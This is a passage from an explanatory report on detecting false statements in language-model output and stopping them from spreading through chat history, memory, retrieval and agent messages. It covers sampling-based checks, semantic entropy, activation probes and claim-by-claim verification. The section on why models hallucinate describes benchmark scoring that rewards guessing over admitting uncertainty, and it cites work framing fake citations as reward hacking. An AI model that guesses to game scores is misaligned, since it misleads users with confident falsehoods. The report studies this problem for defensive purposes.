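# Detecting false statements in text written by language models and keeping them out of later prompts

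## False statements in generated text and the routes by which they are reused

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. A user's request is called the prompt. The model normally reads much other text before it answers, such as the operator's instructions, worked examples, the earlier conversation, documents from a search, and messages from other programs. The prompt and this other text together form the model's context. The model bases its answer only on this context and what it learned in training.

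Some of what language models write is false, and the false sentences are as fluent as the true ones. Researchers call false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact a hallucination. A good recent figure for false answers from systems in public use is 12%, from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). In June 2026, the researchers put ordinary voters' questions to six widely used models with web search switched on. They checked 900 English answers against ones they had compiled from official sources, and found 6% inaccurate and another 6% out of date. One model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The 12% figure probably overstates the nationwide rate for such questions, since the team picked ten states partly for their recent rule changes and lawsuits. The team also reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may behave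 differently from the consumer apps.

A wrong answer first harms the person who asked, and it can do more harm if it is saved. Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant, which runs on a language model, how long the warranty on a kettle lasts. Under the shop's policy, it lasts 24 months, but the assistant writes 36 and the software saves the answer.

### Five routes back into the context

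Developers can reuse the saved answer as a demonstration, an example placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. A developer who wants the assistant to sound friendlier might pick the kettle exchange for its tone. The prompt then contains both the wrong figure and an example of answering a warranty question without looking anything up.

The most common route is conversation history. Chat software typically sends the earlier turns back to the model with each new question. When the same customer asks "Until what date am I covered?", the model reads its earlier answer of 36 months and may use it to calculate the date.

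Some assistants are agents, meaning the model works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a search engine or an order database. Many agents have a memory, a store of records from past tasks. Weeks later, an agent can retrieve a record that lists a 36-month warranty for the kettle and use it in another customer's case.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and puts the results into the prompt. If the shop adds old support tickets to the collection, a search for "kettle warranty" may return the ticket alongside or ahead of the policy. The same thing happens on the open web. Schaul and Duncan's Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) traced a wrong congressional district for a Georgia county to a small website that ChatGPT had cited. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner was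 surprised that a chatbot was using it and corrected the page.

Finally, agents send each other messages, which usually state a conclusion without the grounds for it. The support agent might tell a refunds agent that the kettle "is within its 36-month warranty", and the refunds agent, which has never had the policy in its context, approves a replacement.

The routes differ in how long an error lasts and how many people it reaches. An error in one conversation's history normally affects only that conversation, while an error in a shared memory or document collection remains until somebody removes it. False figures in the context also vary in how much they change the next answer.

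### Why language models state falsehoods

In the influential paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation for such errors has two parts, one for each stage of training.

The first part concerns pretraining, the stage in which the model learns the patterns of its training text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with a task that looks easier, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the judging: count a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above some threshold. So a model that cannot sort valid statements from invalid ones will also write invalid ones. In their notation,

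error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of statements judged wrongly in a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. A birthday has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often real text and the model's own text land above the threshold. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

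The remaining factor is the misclassification rate, which is high for arbitrary facts. No pattern connects a stranger's name to a birthday, so a model that has seen the date once or never has little information to judge it by. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), contrasts such one-off details with recurring regularities like grammar, which do not produce unavoidable errors. The warranty period of one shop's kettle is also a one-off detail.

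Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed table and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, also notes that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

The second part addresses why models so often fail to abstain. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests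 are in effect training them to guess when they are unsure.

One proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question, award one point for a correct answer and deduct t/(1−t) points for a mistake. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points by answering, which is above zero only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right loses six points on average.

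The pretraining argument is a proof under stated assumptions, but the claim about grading is less certain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but do not separate the two empirically. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the incentive explanation. Its experiments added a reward for "I don't know" during training, and moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is good evidence that incentives can change how often a model guesses, but it is harder to establish whether leaderboard scoring made commercial models guess in the first place.

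### False, unsupported and machine-written

"Hallucination" covers both factuality errors, which contradict the world or an agreed reference, and faithfulness errors, which contradict or lack support in the material the model was given. If the policy says 24 months and was in the assistant's context, the answer "36 months" is both kinds of error. If a search had instead returned an old ticket with the wrong figure and the assistant had copied it correctly, the answer would be faithful but false. If the assistant had written "24 months" with only an unrelated document in its context, the answer would be true but unsupported.

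Published definitions draw this line in different places. Kalai and colleagues mention an older division into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. Their intrinsic example is a request to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", to which DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials even though the word was in the prompt. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) counts factual errors, logical contradictions and groundless fabrications all as hallucinations. Hallucination rates from two studies may therefore cover different kinds of error.

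The difference between an unsupported claim and a false one matters when building a check. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of agents on 230 real-world finance requests, splits each answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked on their own. It checks whether the log of the agent's searches and calculations supports each claim, and then whether the available evidence, including new outside sources where needed, confirms or refutes it. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the log doesn't support it and the evidence refutes it. If the benchmark had counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms, because the second check confirmed them.

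The opposite mistake, accepting a false statement because something supports it, is more dangerous for reused text. In *AgenticFinBench*, an agent that repeats an error from one of its tools still has support for the claim, because the error is in the log. The kettle answer can gain support in the same way. Nothing supported the figure of 36 months when the assistant first wrote it. Once the ticket is in the searchable collection, the next assistant to give that figure can cite the ticket, and a check for support alone will pass the claim.

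A detector of machine-written text cannot determine whether a statement is true. If an employee types "36 months" and a model writes "24", the detector cannot establish whether either figure is right. Studies of human readers have often confused authorship with truth by asking only whether an item is real or fake. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) note in *Can Humans Tell?* that a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation.

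*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) classifies model-written misinformation by type, domain, source, user intent and kind of error. A user who asks for a news story and receives invented names and dates has produced misinformation unintentionally, while one who asks the model to make a false story more convincing has done so on purpose. ChatGPT at the time refused 95% of bare requests for "a piece of misinformation" but none of the requests to rewrite a misleading passage persuasively. A stored sentence doesn't show which kind of user it came from, and most of what can go wrong in the shop's system is accidental.

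### Scoring a detector

A detector, whether a person or a program, looks for false statements, so in the usual vocabulary a false statement is a "positive". This takes some getting used to, because a true positive is then a false statement that the detector correctly flagged. Suppose the shop has 1,000 saved answers, of which 120 are false, and a detector flags 150 of them:

| | Flagged | Passed |
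|---|---|---|
| False answers (120) | 90 true positives | 30 false negatives |
| True answers (880) | 60 false positives | 820 true negatives |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 90 of 150, or 60%. Recall is the share of false answers that the detector catches, 90 of 120, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of true answers that it flags, 60 of 880, or about 7%. Low precision wastes reviewers' time and causes good answers to be thrown out, while low recall leaves false answers, such as the one about the kettle, in the store.

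Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone has to look for errors among the answers that nobody flagged. In a field test reported in *K-FinHallu* (2026), human assessors marked 960 of 2,265 answers from a working financial chatbot as errors of some kind. Experts then inspected 434 of the marked answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The assessors were not asked to detect hallucinations specifically, but if their marking is treated as a hallucination detector, its precision was about 52%. Its recall is unknown because the experts did not inspect the 1,305 unmarked answers.

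Most automatic detectors produce a score and flag text that scores above a chosen threshold. AUROC evaluates the scores without needing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three false answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible false–true pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends on the texts being tested as well as the detector. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) reports that Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, reached 0.55 on text from Claude and at least 0.88 on text from several other models.

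### What readers catch unaided

In an early test of whether model-written falsehoods are harder to spot than human ones, Chen and Shu recruited ten people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, and asked them to label news items "factual" or "nonfactual" from reading alone. The participants caught 40.7% of false stories that humans had written. They caught 38.4% when ChatGPT had paraphrased such stories, 24.2% when it had rewritten them in a calm, serious style with the same content, and 21.4% when it had expanded a false sentence into a full story. They caught only 9.6% of stories that ChatGPT had hallucinated, with false details scattered through ordinary-looking news, though these had no human-written counterpart with the same meaning.

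Language models used as detectors mostly showed the same drop. In a set of political stories, GPT-4 caught 48.6% of the human-written false items and 34.8% of ChatGPT's rewrites. Celebrity gossip was one of the exceptions, with GPT-4 catching 3.8% of the human-written false items and 5.3% of the rewrites.

These results matter to the history of the subject, but the study had only ten raters, and every item was false. The success rates therefore measure only recall. A participant who labelled everything "nonfactual" would have scored 100% and been indistinguishable from an expert.

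Later work has included true items. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly judged the truthfulness of 75.1% of fake AI-written items and 65.8% of true ones, which gives a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 34%. They caught a far larger share of the false items than Chen and Shu's readers did, but they also rejected a third of the true ones. The two studies used different items and raters, so the gap does not show that people have improved. *D-SECURE* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on automatic detectors, in which older classifiers handled simple model-written misinformation but had difficulty with more complex, interleaved text. Newer models tend to do better, especially when prompted to reason step by step, and web search improves their results further.

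Loth and colleagues asked 1,054 participants to rate, on separate scales, whether a human or a machine had written each item and whether it was genuine. Across 2,318 judgments, the authorship ratings did not differ reliably between human and machine text. About 98% of the items were machine-written, so this comparison relies on few human-written examples. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o.

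In the same study, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, as participants increasingly called everything fake. Few of them got that far (the median was 12 items), so the exact turning point is uncertain, but staff who read through many saved answers may show the same decline. Even a fresh reader would find nothing odd in the sentence "Your kettle has a 36-month warranty" without the warranty policy to check it against.

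## Checking a statement without outside sources

A checker who doesn't have the warranty policy can still test the sentence "Your kettle has a 36-month warranty" by using the model that wrote it. Software can ask the model the question again and see whether the answer changes. It can also read the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Both approaches measure how sure the model is, or look for behavior that usually accompanies its errors. Neither checks the warranty itself, so a false statement can pass if the model is confident in it.

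### Asking again and comparing the answers

To write an answer, a language model repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software always picks the most likely token when the temperature is 0, but at 1 it picks each token with the probability the model computed, so the same question can get a different answer on each attempt.

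*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why a model's token probabilities can help detect false statements. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many continuations are about equally likely, and the one the model picks will probably be false. The simplest detector therefore flags sentences that contain improbable tokens. It can't be used with some commercial services, because they don't reveal the probabilities. It can also flag true sentences, because a token can be improbable only because the model could have worded the same fact in several ways.

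SelfCheckGPT avoids the first problem by comparing finished text. It generates several more answers to the same question at a higher temperature, then compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. The sentence's score is its average disagreement with the new answers, normally from 0 to 1. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of measuring disagreement. One uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another. Another prompts a language model to judge whether the new answer supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

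Suppose the shop's software asks the model about the kettle ten more times, and six answers give 36 months, three give 24 and one gives 12. The sentence "Your kettle has a 36-month warranty" disagrees with four of the ten answers, so it scores 0.4. If the assistant had originally written the correct figure of 24 months, that sentence would have scored 0.7, a more suspicious score than the false one received. The score measures how often the model's other answers disagree with a statement, so it is a good guide to truth only when the model is usually right.

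To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, drew 20 further samples for each, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Comparing samples identified false sentences considerably better than token probabilities did. But 73% of the sentences contained an error, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a precision of 73%, compared with 12% in a store where 12% of the answers are false.

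### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reduce the disagreement to a single number for each question. Their target is the confabulation, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that it changes with irrelevant details such as the seed of the random number generator. One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. The calculation has three steps:

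1. Ask the question about ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, according to an NLI model or a general language model.
3. Take the share p of answers in each group and compute −Σ p ln p over the groups.

For the kettle, "24 months" and "two years" go in the same group. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

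A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, because ln 1 is 0. The software flags the question if the entropy is above a chosen threshold. Unlike SelfCheckGPT's score, the entropy is a property of the question, so "36 months" and "24 months" both get 0.90.

Another version weights each group by the model's probabilities instead of counting answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well, so the method can run on a model that returns only text.

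The grouping step can separate answers that agree. When the researchers asked a model when a broadcaster's digital service had launched, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the software put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. "24 months" and "24 months from delivery" would cause the same problem in the shop.

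Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions (trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and arithmetic word problems) with six openly available models. The method's average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations.

The remaining baseline, P(True), reached 0.698. Its prompt contains the model's own answer, some alternatives, and a question about whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model gives to the word "True". Its performance varies a lot between models. On the arithmetic problems, *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for Mistral Small 24B and 0.41, which is worse than guessing, for Llama 3.2 3B.

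### Errors that repeat

If all ten answers give "36 months", the entropy is 0 and the false figure passes with the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues exclude from their definition of confabulation any error that a model makes consistently, for example because its training text contained a common misconception, and they say the method does not guarantee factuality. Their AUROC of 0.790 counts consistent errors too, so it understates how well entropy detects confabulations. But it is the relevant measure for someone cleaning a store of saved answers, since a consistent error does at least as much harm there as a confabulation.

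Text in the context can make a model repeat the same error across samples. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B on trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Adding the passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. Those passages were correct, but a model that reads an old support ticket with the wrong figure may copy it just as consistently. Entropy is also a weaker signal for errors that follow from an earlier one. A developer who wants to recheck the kettle answer by resampling should therefore ask in a fresh context, without the saved answer or anything derived from it. This removes the influence of the ticket, but not of anything false that the model learned in training.

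High entropy is much stronger evidence of error than low entropy is of correctness. If ten answers to a question with one right answer split six, three and one, at least four must be wrong, but ten answers could all agree and still be wrong. The score is therefore more useful for choosing questions to look up, or for filtering out doubtful worked examples, than for certifying an answer as true.

### Getting by with fewer samples

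Generating ten extra answers for every answer takes a lot of computation, and small samples make a model look too certain. If the software asks about the kettle twice and gets "36 months" both times, the counting formula gives an entropy of 0. Ciosek and colleagues treat the two answers as limited evidence about an unknown distribution. Suppose three warranty periods are possible and, before asking, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally plausible. The expected entropy is then 0.83 nats before any answer, 0.78 after two matching answers and 0.47 after ten matching answers.

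Their full estimator also uses the model's probabilities. If the model gave the sentence "It lasts 36 months" a probability of 0.5, the meaning "36 months" must have a probability of at least 0.5, whatever other wordings exist. Finally, the software keeps sampling on questions where its estimate is still imprecise and stops early on the rest. On average, the method needed 59% as many samples as the original to reach the same AUROC. Its advantage is largest with few samples. On trivia questions with Llama 2, it scored 0.737 with two samples, compared with 0.670 for counting. With five samples, the scores were 0.763 and 0.734.

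A developer also has to decide how much a model's answers must disagree before the software flags a question. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, base this threshold on an acceptable rate of false alarms. They collect calibration questions that the model reliably answers correctly and compute several resampling scores for each, including semantic entropy and the overlap in wording between answers. They then compute a p-value for a new question on each score by counting the calibration questions that score at least as high. If two of 99 calibration questions do, the p-value is (1 + 2)/(1 + 99), or 0.03. The software flags the question if any of its p-values is small enough, and the cut-offs become stricter as the number of scores grows.

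Li and colleagues found the combination more consistent across four model families and two sets of questions than any single score, each of which did badly in at least one test. The promised false-alarm rate holds only if new questions resemble the calibration questions. Since every score compares repeated answers, combining them doesn't help detect an error the model makes every time.

### Long answers

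A paragraph can contain twenty claims, some true and some false. Two good paragraphs on the same subject may also mention different facts, so comparing whole paragraphs would exaggerate how much they disagree. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of new answers to those questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

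A simpler approach has since done better. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared many variants on five models from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and its mini version, and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and 400 short texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, plus ten more samples of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia.

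The method they recommend takes each claim in the original text and uses an NLI model to estimate whether each new sample entails it. The average of these estimates is the claim's confidence score. This method's AUROC was the highest or within 0.01 of the highest in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The highest AUROC in each combination ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 for the biographies and from 0.67 to 0.72 for the other subjects. Scoring whole sentences instead of claims was worse, with a maximum AUROC of 0.72.

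Turning claims into questions never scored above 0.66. Bouchard and colleagues illustrate the problem with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, so varied answers don't indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer. The approach may have worked better for Farquhar and colleagues because they used larger units that contained several facts.

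Bouchard and colleagues varied the number of samples and found almost no gain beyond five. They also tried deleting the half of the claims with the lowest confidence from biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%. But this deleted more true claims than false ones, about 27 true and 23 false out of every 100 original claims.

### Training a probe on the model's activations

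A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists as input and estimates a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true.

To train a linear probe, a developer collects statements already known to be true or false, runs each one through the model, and saves the list of numbers from one layer, often at the last token. A standard fitting procedure (logistic regression) then finds a weight for each number. The probe's output is

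score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the saved list, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Checking a new statement takes one weighted sum, and the model itself stays the same. The layer matters, so developers usually try several and keep the one that does best on held-out examples.

An influential early example is SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes its design. The classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it is not strictly linear. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on activations from five layers of two models, OPT 6.7B and Llama 2 7B. To check that it had not merely learned the subject matter, they trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge back to their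 training data, adapts the method to multiple-choice questions. It scores the question with each option attached and chooses the option with the highest score.

SAPLMA needs statements labeled true or false, which take work to collect. Kossen and colleagues avoid this by training a linear probe to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low. They ask the model a question, save the activations from its main answer, then sample ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy. Once trained, the probe makes its estimate in a single pass, without the ten extra answers. It works fairly well even on activations saved before the model starts its answer.

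On questions like those in training, these probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new kinds of question they did better, by 2 to 11 AUROC points (out of 100) depending on the model. They still predicted errors less well than the sampling methods did. Like entropy itself, a probe trained to predict it should also miss false answers that the model repeats every time, because those answers have low entropy.

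### Flagging invented names and dates as the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as it appears. They restricted the task to entities such as names, dates and citations because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, while a claim may spread over a whole sentence.

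Obeso and colleagues started from 2,280 existing prompts that ask for long factual answers and wrote about ten times as many new ones, covering biographies, citations, court cases and other topics. Models answered a selection of these prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each entity in the answers as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information. They counted the last two as hallucinations, so some of their "hallucinated" entities may be true but hard to find online. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test with errors planted in Wikipedia text, the labelling caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

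The probe reads activations from a layer near the end of the model. Training rewards the probe if at least one token in a false entity scores high, since only some of the tokens may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with LoRA, which adds small trainable adjustments to the model's own layers.

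The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The baseline column gives the best of three uncertainty scores: semantic entropy, next-token entropy, and perplexity (which is higher when the model assigns its own text a lower probability).

| Test | Best uncertainty baseline | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, not in training | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
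| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems, not in training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The linear probe has a large lead on long answers, but the comparison leaves out the claim-by-claim check that Bouchard and colleagues later found to work best. That check scored 0.67 to 0.79 on other models and texts, so it might have narrowed the gap. On short answers, the linear probe doesn't always score highest. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, next-token entropy scored 0.94 on trivia and the linear probe scored 0.92.

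A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 can still raise many false alarms. The LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated entities in long factual answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. If the same rates applied to the shop's 1,000 saved answers, of which 120 are false, the probe would catch about 87 false answers and flag 88 true ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

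Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to interrupt the model. When any token's score passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with "I don't know". Without interruptions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The interruptions raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for production.

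The method also has trouble with errors in how real things relate to each other. For example, 36-month warranties exist, but this kettle does not have one. The researchers did not train the probes to find contradictions with a supplied document either, which is the kind of error the assistant makes when the policy is in its context.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe learns whatever separates the true examples from the false ones in its training data, and this may have little to do with truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens with RAGTruth, a collection of model responses that people have checked against the source material. The responses come from three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. Llama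 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions but in only about half of its other responses.

Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a "detector" that labels every business description a hallucination and everything else correct. It doesn't use the content of the answer, yet its AUROC was 0.71. The published figures on the same dataset were 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, the leading method at the time. A probe can easily learn the same shortcut, because the business prompts contain data in a distinctive format. When the researchers trained a linear probe to recognise that format from the activations, it was right every time.

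Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and that of SAPLMA fell from 0.75 to 0.55. ReDeEP, which has settings to tune but no classifier to train, fell from 0.73 to 0.52. Switching between tasks within RAGTruth also lowered performance sharply. They cite earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which merely negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance.

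A change of language can have a similar effect. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested four Llama and Mistral models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Classifiers trained on activations in the test language beat SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. On Urdu questions about capitals, classifiers trained on English averaged only about 0.52, while those trained on Urdu averaged 0.70. Training on all five languages together recovered most of the loss, averaging 0.67 for Urdu.

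These failures seem to conflict with the results of Obeso and colleagues, whose probes did as well on unseen medical questions as on familiar ones. But Obeso and colleagues trained on a much wider mixture of topics and looked for a narrower kind of error. They also labelled their training data and medical test with the same procedure, so the definition of a hallucination stayed the same across subjects. Between RAGTruth and SQuAD, the labelling changed as well, from human annotators to a language model that compared answers with a reference. No study here separates the effects of these differences. Even in the work of Obeso and colleagues, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

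Dubanowska and colleagues advise developers to target specific, well-defined errors instead of building a general hallucination detector. They suggest, for example, detecting whether the model has learned about a given entity, or when it switches from the supplied documents to what it learned in training. They also recommend comparing any new detector with a trivial rule and a plain linear probe, testing it on a dataset it has not seen, and checking that it responds sensibly to negation. For the shop, this would mean training a probe on wrong warranty periods, prices and dates in the assistant's own answers, and retesting it whenever the product range or the customers' language changes.

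### Cost, delay and access

| Method | Extra work per answer | Access needed | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Several new answers, then comparisons | Text only | None |
| Semantic entropy (counting version) | About ten new answers, then grouping | Text only | None |
| Bayesian entropy estimate | About 59% as many new answers | Text and probabilities | A small set of questions |
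| SAPLMA or a linear probe | One small calculation | Activations | Statements labelled true or false |
| Semantic entropy probe | One small calculation | Activations | Questions, with entropy computed in advance |
| Token-level entity probe | One small calculation per token | Activations | Answers with each entity labelled |

Kossen and colleagues estimate that sampling methods take five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. The delay can grow by much less, because a service can generate the new answers in parallel, but it can't start comparing them until they are finished. Long texts also require many comparisons. Checking an answer with 25 claims against ten samples takes 250 calls to the NLI model. A linear probe adds almost no computation to what the model is already doing, and it can flag a possible false statement in the middle of a sentence.

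Access to the model often determines which method a team can use. A team that uses a closed model through a web service receives text and perhaps token probabilities, so it can resample but can't read activations. A team that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can do both.

A developer can partly work around this for closed models by feeding the finished answer into an open-weight model and running the probe on that model's activations. This also works for old text. When Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five open models and tested each on the others' answers, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own answers. The method requires an extra pass over the text, and the researchers did not try it on closed models. Every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, probably because a large model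 states facts that a small one lacks the knowledge to assess.

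## Checking claims against outside evidence

If a model has learned the wrong warranty period and repeats it every time, resampling won't reveal the error. Comparing the answer with the shop's warranty policy will. Most systems that check long texts against outside evidence follow the same procedure:

1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Set aside anything that no evidence could settle, such as an opinion.
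4. Search for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score or a decision.

Suppose the support assistant saves this note: "The customer bought the K200 kettle in March 2025. It has a 36-month warranty, so she is covered until March 2028. She was very patient." If every step works, the result looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
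|---|---|---|
| Customer 5512 bought a K200 kettle in March 2025 | Order record | Supported |
| The K200 kettle has a 36-month warranty | Warranty policy (24 months) | Contradicted |
| Customer 5512's kettle is covered until March 2028 | Order record and policy (March 2027) | Contradicted |
| Customer 5512 was very patient | None | Not checkable |

In practice, every step can fail.

### From text to claims

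The approach goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which checked biographies written by language models. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones, so a single verdict on any of those would be wrong about part of the sentence.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove the context needed to understand them. FActScore's method did not replace pronouns, so one biography produced the claim "His notable film credits include *The Game*." In the kettle note, "It has a 36-month warranty" would be a useless search query, and a judge model could match it to any product with that warranty.

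SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) added a step that rewrites vague references and another that drops irrelevant claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that the relevance step also dropped claims that evidence could have settled. This fault is serious when checking stored text because nobody sees the missing claim. If the software discards the warranty claim as irrelevant, it may approve the kettle note after confirming only the purchase date.

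VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with its qualifiers. The extracting model also receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns during extraction. Three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. However, Song and colleagues omitted SAFE's relevance step from this test to save time and money, so SAFE's lists kept some claims that the step should remove, such as "3.2 is a number."

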